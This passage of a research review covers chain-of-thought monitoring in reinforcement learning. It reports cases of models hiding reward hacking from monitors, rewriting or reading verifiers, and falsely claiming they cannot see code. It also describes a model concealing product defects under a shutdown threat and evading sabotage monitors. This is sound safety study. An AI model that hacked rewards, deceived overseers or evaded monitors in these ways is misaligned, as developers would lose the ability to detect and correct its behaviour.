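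Chance can also make a checkpoint look better than it is. If twenty checkpoints all cheat on 10% of planted tasks and each is tested on 50 such tasks, the lowest-scoring checkpoint will show two hacks or fewer, an apparent rate of 4% or less, about nine times out of ten. Retesting that checkpoint on new tasks corrects for chance, but not for real differences between planted hacks and others. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the fewest planted hacks may therefore be keeping the one that has moved furthest toward some other kind of hack.

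*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that ordinary training already includes many imperfect measures of good behavior, and that some are more useful in training while others are more useful held back for testing. This seems right, and it makes choosing which measures to train on a practical question. Adding a measure to the reward may improve the agent, but it leaves developers with one fewer way to check whether it did.

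A developer who misses the right moment to stop training may still be able to fix the problem, but only after noticing it. They can go back to a checkpoint from before the hidden cheating began, if one exists. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports another possible repair, which is to train the model further with a reward for reasoning that carries information about its output. The paper tested this on a small model that had learned to evade a CoT monitor. In one version of the training, the share of remaining hacks that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 54.5%, though it also flagged 20.1% of the honest attempts. In the full version, false alarms stayed rare, and the share of programs that really worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%.

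### Whether to update the monitor

Hobbhahn's warning was about a static monitor, so a developer could try to avoid the problem by improving the monitor as the agent changes. An agent that finds a blind spot in a static monitor can exploit it for the rest of training. If the developer closes each blind spot soon after the agent finds it, hidden hacks might never be rewarded enough to become common. Mowshowitz expects an updated monitor to fail too, presumably because the agent would learn to get past each new version.

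Neither offers an experiment. Anwar and colleagues did repeat their Python experiment with a different model as the monitor and got much the same result. But this monitor was also fixed throughout training, so the result shows only that the failure was not specific to one model.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes one way to do this updating. It pits a "Hacker", a model that looks for ways to exploit a reward, against an "Auditor" that learns to detect them. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when its average confidence in the Hacker's recent work rises above a threshold, which the method treats as a sign that hacks are going undetected. The Hacker would have nothing to learn from if the Auditor improved too quickly, and new hacks would be missed if it improved too slowly. The method also stores old hacks so that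 training continues to include them.

The rule for updating the monitor makes sense because the Hacker is supposed to hack. In an ordinary training run, the monitor may find nothing suspicious because the agent has stopped hacking. To update the monitor correctly, developers need examples of the hacks it missed, which again requires one of the independent checks. No update can help a monitor that reads only the chain of thought once that reasoning shows no sign of the cheating.

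*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cautiously supports updating evaluators together with the models they judge, but warns that the two may settle into "a newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking." Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, raises a related concern about probes. He says that after training against a frozen probe, researchers can probably build a new one that still works. If they rebuild the probe every hundred steps during training, however, the model may end up with internal activity that no probe can read easily. Developers would still have a reason to rebuild it regularly, because doing so would probably make the technique more effective at its immediate job.

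### Using the monitor only after training

The remaining alternative is rejection sampling, in which the developer uses the monitor only on the finished agent and discards the attempts it flags. The agent cannot learn to hide its intent from this, because its weights no longer change, and MacDermott's argument for testing over training applies almost exactly. OpenAI's researchers compared rejection sampling with putting the monitor in the reward and reported "mixed results" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

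A likely reason is that filtering helps least on hard tasks. On an easy task, say the baseline agent solves the problem honestly in 50 of 100 attempts and hacks it in 10. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks would leave 50 honest solutions and 1 hack. On a hard task, the agent might solve the problem honestly in 2 attempts and hack it in 90. The same monitor would leave 2 honest solutions and 9 hacks, so a developer who picks one of the remaining solutions will usually pick a hack. The developer could reject every attempt when the monitor flags many of them, but then the task would remain unsolved.

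Wong and colleagues tested screening, which drops flagged attempts from training and so lies between filtering and penalizing. When the monitor was a probe, their model no longer learned to shift its internal activity, but it still hacked by using blind spots that the probe had from the start. When the monitor was a language model acting as a judge, screening did not help.

Developers can also train an agent with no penalty, remove its flagged attempts and train a new model on the rest. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists this option but notes that when MacDiarmid and colleagues tried it, the new model still hacked its rewards, possibly because it had learned the tendency from attempts that contained no hack.

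## What later training runs show about how much pressure does damage

After the 2025 experiments, OpenAI recommended that developers avoid "strong optimization pressure" on the chains of thought of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It hoped that later research would find a way to train the reasoning directly without teaching models to hide their intent.

If a company leaves an agent's reasoning alone during training, the reasoning may contain text that breaks the company's rules on what users can see. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarize or clean up the reasoning for users. The company can then train that model to write presentable text without changing the agent.

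Hubinger objected that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even without any pressure on that reasoning, so following the recommendation might not be enough. The recommendation also includes no threshold for what counts as strong pressure. In 2026, it emerged that both OpenAI and Anthropic had accidentally put some pressure on their models' reasoning.

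### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

OpenAI disclosed that it had exposed the chain of thought to some of its graders while training several recent models. A grader is a language model that scores the record of an attempt, and this score contributes to the reward. OpenAI found the mistake by checking past training runs with an automated system it had built to detect such exposure.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, read OpenAI's account before publication and responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed.

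OpenAI compared a grader that could read the chain of thought with one that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

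OpenAI also deliberately put pressure on the reasoning in experiments, for example to make it sound more confident. It tried various amounts of training, but the properties it targeted did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood's reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

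### What the tests could have missed

OpenAI's comparison could still miss a small effect on the grader that would matter in a very large training run. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, the comparison can't rule out that access changes 1% of the scores.

Redwood gives an example in which the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only for those. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. The model might learn to stop mentioning these goals without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

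Fifteen in a million could still be a lot of text. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the example would affect about 150 million of them. If access to the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores instead, the number would be 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks 1.5 billion tokens may be more than almost any published study has used to measure how quickly such training damages monitorability.

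Redwood suggests measuring the pressure by how much of the variation in reward comes from the grader's access to the reasoning. Its rough rule is that if the standard deviation of that effect is one ten-thousandth of the reward's total standard deviation, a million attempts should change the reasoning about as much as 100 attempts in which that effect determined the entire reward. Redwood expects this to hold for simple training methods that change the model in small steps. It knows of no strong evidence against the rule but says frontier companies probably know much more about this.

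The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident taught these models to suppress power-seeking goals, or something similarly concerning. Even if it did, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action when they took one. Developers would mainly lose earlier evidence of the models' inclinations, and later models trained on their outputs might inherit the problem.

This assessment depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Its staff told Redwood that they considered the power-seeking example unlikely but could not share their reasons. Before publishing, they added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Still, the reviewer writes that someone who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively would not find the evidence convincing.

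### Anthropic's larger exposure

Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A commenter quotes Anthropic as saying that the error was confined to office tasks, tasks using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments.

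Another, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6 to grading, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

Redwood argues that checking 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. If the exposed samples were spread evenly, the check would miss them only about once in 4,000 times. But it would catch an error affecting 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time. Redwood instead suggests changing only the chain of thought in many recorded attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

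In the same post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He does not think the accidents are the main reason. He thinks Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, so ordinary training on the output would also affect how they reason. If he is right, removing every accidental exposure would fix only a small part of the problem.

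### Why the accidents do not contradict the 2025 result

In the 2025 experiment, OpenAI used a monitor that looked specifically for cheating, and every flag lowered the agent's reward. In the accident, OpenAI detected no effect on scores from the grader's access to the reasoning, and the affected grader scored only a small share of attempts, so the pressure on the average attempt was probably much weaker. DeepMind also found that models have difficulty learning to satisfy conflicting rewards, which is another reason to expect weak pressure to have little effect.

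The comparison has limits. Redwood's review does not say what the graders were scoring, so some may have penalized reasoning about cheating. The total amount of pressure may also have been large, because frontier training runs are much bigger than experiments. OpenAI also measured the two cases differently. In 2025 it used a ground-truth check to count the hacks that the monitor missed, while the evidence on the accident comes from general monitorability scores, which could miss the loss of a rare kind of disclosure.

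The accidents show that some exposure need not cause a large, general loss of monitorability. They are much weaker evidence about a deliberate light penalty for cheating, because such a penalty would concentrate its pressure on the statements that a monitor needs.

### Penalties that apply only to the output

Penalties on the output can also affect reasoning that nobody grades. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note that came out before *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, calls this "feedback spillover." The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles.

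In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects would activate a detector, then answer with a brief explanation. The researchers lowered its reward each time the explanation contained the word "detector." They did not penalize the chain of thought, but in some runs the word disappeared from it as well.

The model could pass another task only by cheating. It had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros and submit its answer to a program called verifier.py. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so the correct solution always failed. To pass, the model had to read the stored answer or rewrite the program.

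When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the reasoning, and the model passed as often as before. But the model usually wrote "answer" instead, which would hardly fool a monitor.

The researchers then replaced the banned phrase with a judge, gpt-4.1-mini, which read the model's explanations of its commands but not the commands or the chain of thought. The judge penalized explanations that mentioned reading the verifier's code. The model began to refer to this less in its reasoning too. In most attempts, it claimed it couldn't see the code while reading it in the same turn.

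The pass rate was 93.8% without a penalty and 82.6% with the judge. A commenter suggested that this might be good news, because hiding the cheating seemed to lower performance. One of the researchers replied that those runs had lasted only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the reasoning contained even fewer mentions of the verifier's code, and the pass rate rose to 87%. The loss in performance may therefore shrink with more training.

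The same commenter noted that reading a stored answer takes little or no reasoning, so the model lost nothing by leaving it out. The same was probably true of the hack in OpenAI's experiment. Others expected the effect to be weaker in larger models that distinguish more clearly between reasoning and output. Greenblatt's guess about Anthropic's models suggests that size alone may not produce that distinction.

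### How a penalty reaches the reasoning

The training method in the research note applies one reward to everything the model writes in an attempt. One of the researchers described the resulting change to the model roughly as follows:

change = (T + P) × (g_reasoning + g_output)

T is the reward for completing the task, and P, which is zero or negative, is the penalty on the output. The two g terms are the adjustments that would make the attempt's reasoning and its output more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term P × g_reasoning, so a penalty on the output also discourages the reasoning that came before it.

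Suppose two attempts both earn a reward of 1 for passing, but one loses 0.6 because its output admits to reading the answer. Training reinforces that attempt's reasoning with a weight of 0.4 and the other's with a weight of 1. If candid reasoning tends to lead to candid output, candid reasoning gradually becomes less common.

The researcher proposed leaving that term out:

change = T × g_reasoning + (T + P) × g_output

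Both attempts' reasoning would then get a weight of 1. The model could still carry a habit of evasive writing over from its output to its reasoning, since the same network produces both. The research note therefore also tried a simple version of a proposal by Kokotajlo, in which one model (the "mind") writes the reasoning and another (the "face") writes the output. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. In the island task, using two models lengthened training by 30%.

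The face protects the agent's reasoning better than OpenAI's proposed summarizer. An agent with a summarizer still writes the answers that graders score, so penalties on those answers can affect its reasoning. If a separate face writes the answers, the penalties affect that model instead. Kokotajlo hoped that companies already paying for a summarizer might also be willing to use a face.

### Whether lost monitorability can be restored

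*Monitorability Is Trainable*, the October 2026 study that repaired a model after it had learned to evade a monitor, trains the chain of thought directly. OpenAI had advised against putting strong optimization pressure on it. But the study's reward depends on how much the reasoning helps to predict the output, not on whether the reasoning looks innocent.

To calculate this, the researchers sample several attempts at the same task. They ask how likely the model would be to produce a given output after the reasoning that actually preceded it, and after the reasoning from each of the attempts in the group:

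reward = log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability over the group)

They then divide by the length of the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward is zero.

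The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. The model could still raise its reward by developing a private code, so the full method also penalizes it for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of damage:

- **Pressure from a monitor.** The model that had learned to evade a CoT monitor hacked 86.3% of the coding tasks before the repair and 26.6% after the full version of it. The monitor went from catching almost none of the hacks to catching 37.4%. Undetected hacks therefore fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less.
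- **Pressure to be brief.** The researchers rewarded gpt-oss-120b for shorter reasoning, and another model's ratings of its monitorability fell. On science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the average loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.
- **Documents about monitoring.** Another copy of gpt-oss-120b had learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers. Further documents described a CoT monitor and threatened the model with shutdown if its reasoning revealed the concealment. After this training, it denied defects in 55.6% of the cases where one existed, and a monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After the repair, it denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%.

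The last case supports Hubinger's objection. The documents contained no examples of hidden reasoning, and training applied no reward to the chain of thought, but the model still learned to make its concealment harder to detect.

The coding result is encouraging for a developer in OpenAI's position, but researchers have only tested the method on damage they created on purpose, in models weaker than today's best. They have not shown that the repair would last under renewed pressure from a monitor. In the last case, the repaired model was also still less honest than the original, which had denied fewer than 1% of defects.

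### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor anyway

In early 2026, OpenAI repeated its commitment not to put optimization pressure directly on the chains of thought of its frontier models. It also reported that current models were poor at controlling their reasoning. When it gave 13 models instructions such as avoiding certain words in their chains of thought, none succeeded more than 15.4% of the time. In one small open model, further reinforcement learning reduced this ability more than tenfold.

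By September, OpenAI's models had become better at following such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered the question correctly. Astra's control over its reasoning had increased during reinforcement learning.

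OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's reasoning. If so, avoiding direct pressure was not enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI is still investigating why the control increased, but found that it rose along with the model's ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning.

In tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything, most of the loss came from shorter, or sometimes empty, chains of thought. Wording also mattered. On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called its own a way around the rules. OpenAI says this is not necessarily deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording resembles the pressured agent's description of an emptied test as "adjusting expectation."

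Other tests come closer to what Hubinger described. In one, just telling Astra about a CoT monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning. OpenAI did not see this response in GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. It also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the tests point to a greater ability to evade monitors more than to an inclination to do so.

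Monitoring a model's actions remains an important safeguard. OpenAI told Astra to sabotage its systems in a simulated environment and to hide the sabotage from the monitors. A sensitive monitor that could see the whole record caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided the highest alert level.

Astra's design may also have contributed to the loss. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before writing each token. OpenAI is "quite confident" that this did not cause the increase in Astra's *control* over its reasoning. But in November, the Russian business outlet Инк described an OpenAI study of why reasoning had become less transparent between GPT-5 and Astra. The study lists architecture among the causes, along with training methods and efforts to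 save computing power. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking looped designs so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning.

### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI reads its models' reasoning more extensively than it did in 2025. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It uses probes to detect suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and other models to review its reasoning and tool use, and people respond to the alerts. This is compatible with the 2025 recommendation as long as the monitors' verdicts aren't used in the reward. Acting on the alerts may still apply the slight indirect pressure that OpenAI's researchers worried about when they patched loopholes.

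OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not yet said what that limit is. It is also looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* attempts this on a small scale.

Outsiders will be able to check some of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the reasoning behind such behavior would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

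Pachocki expects methods for checking alignment to become less reliable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI companies should share a measure of how well their models predict text and use it to set common safety standards. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026) reports that he wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.
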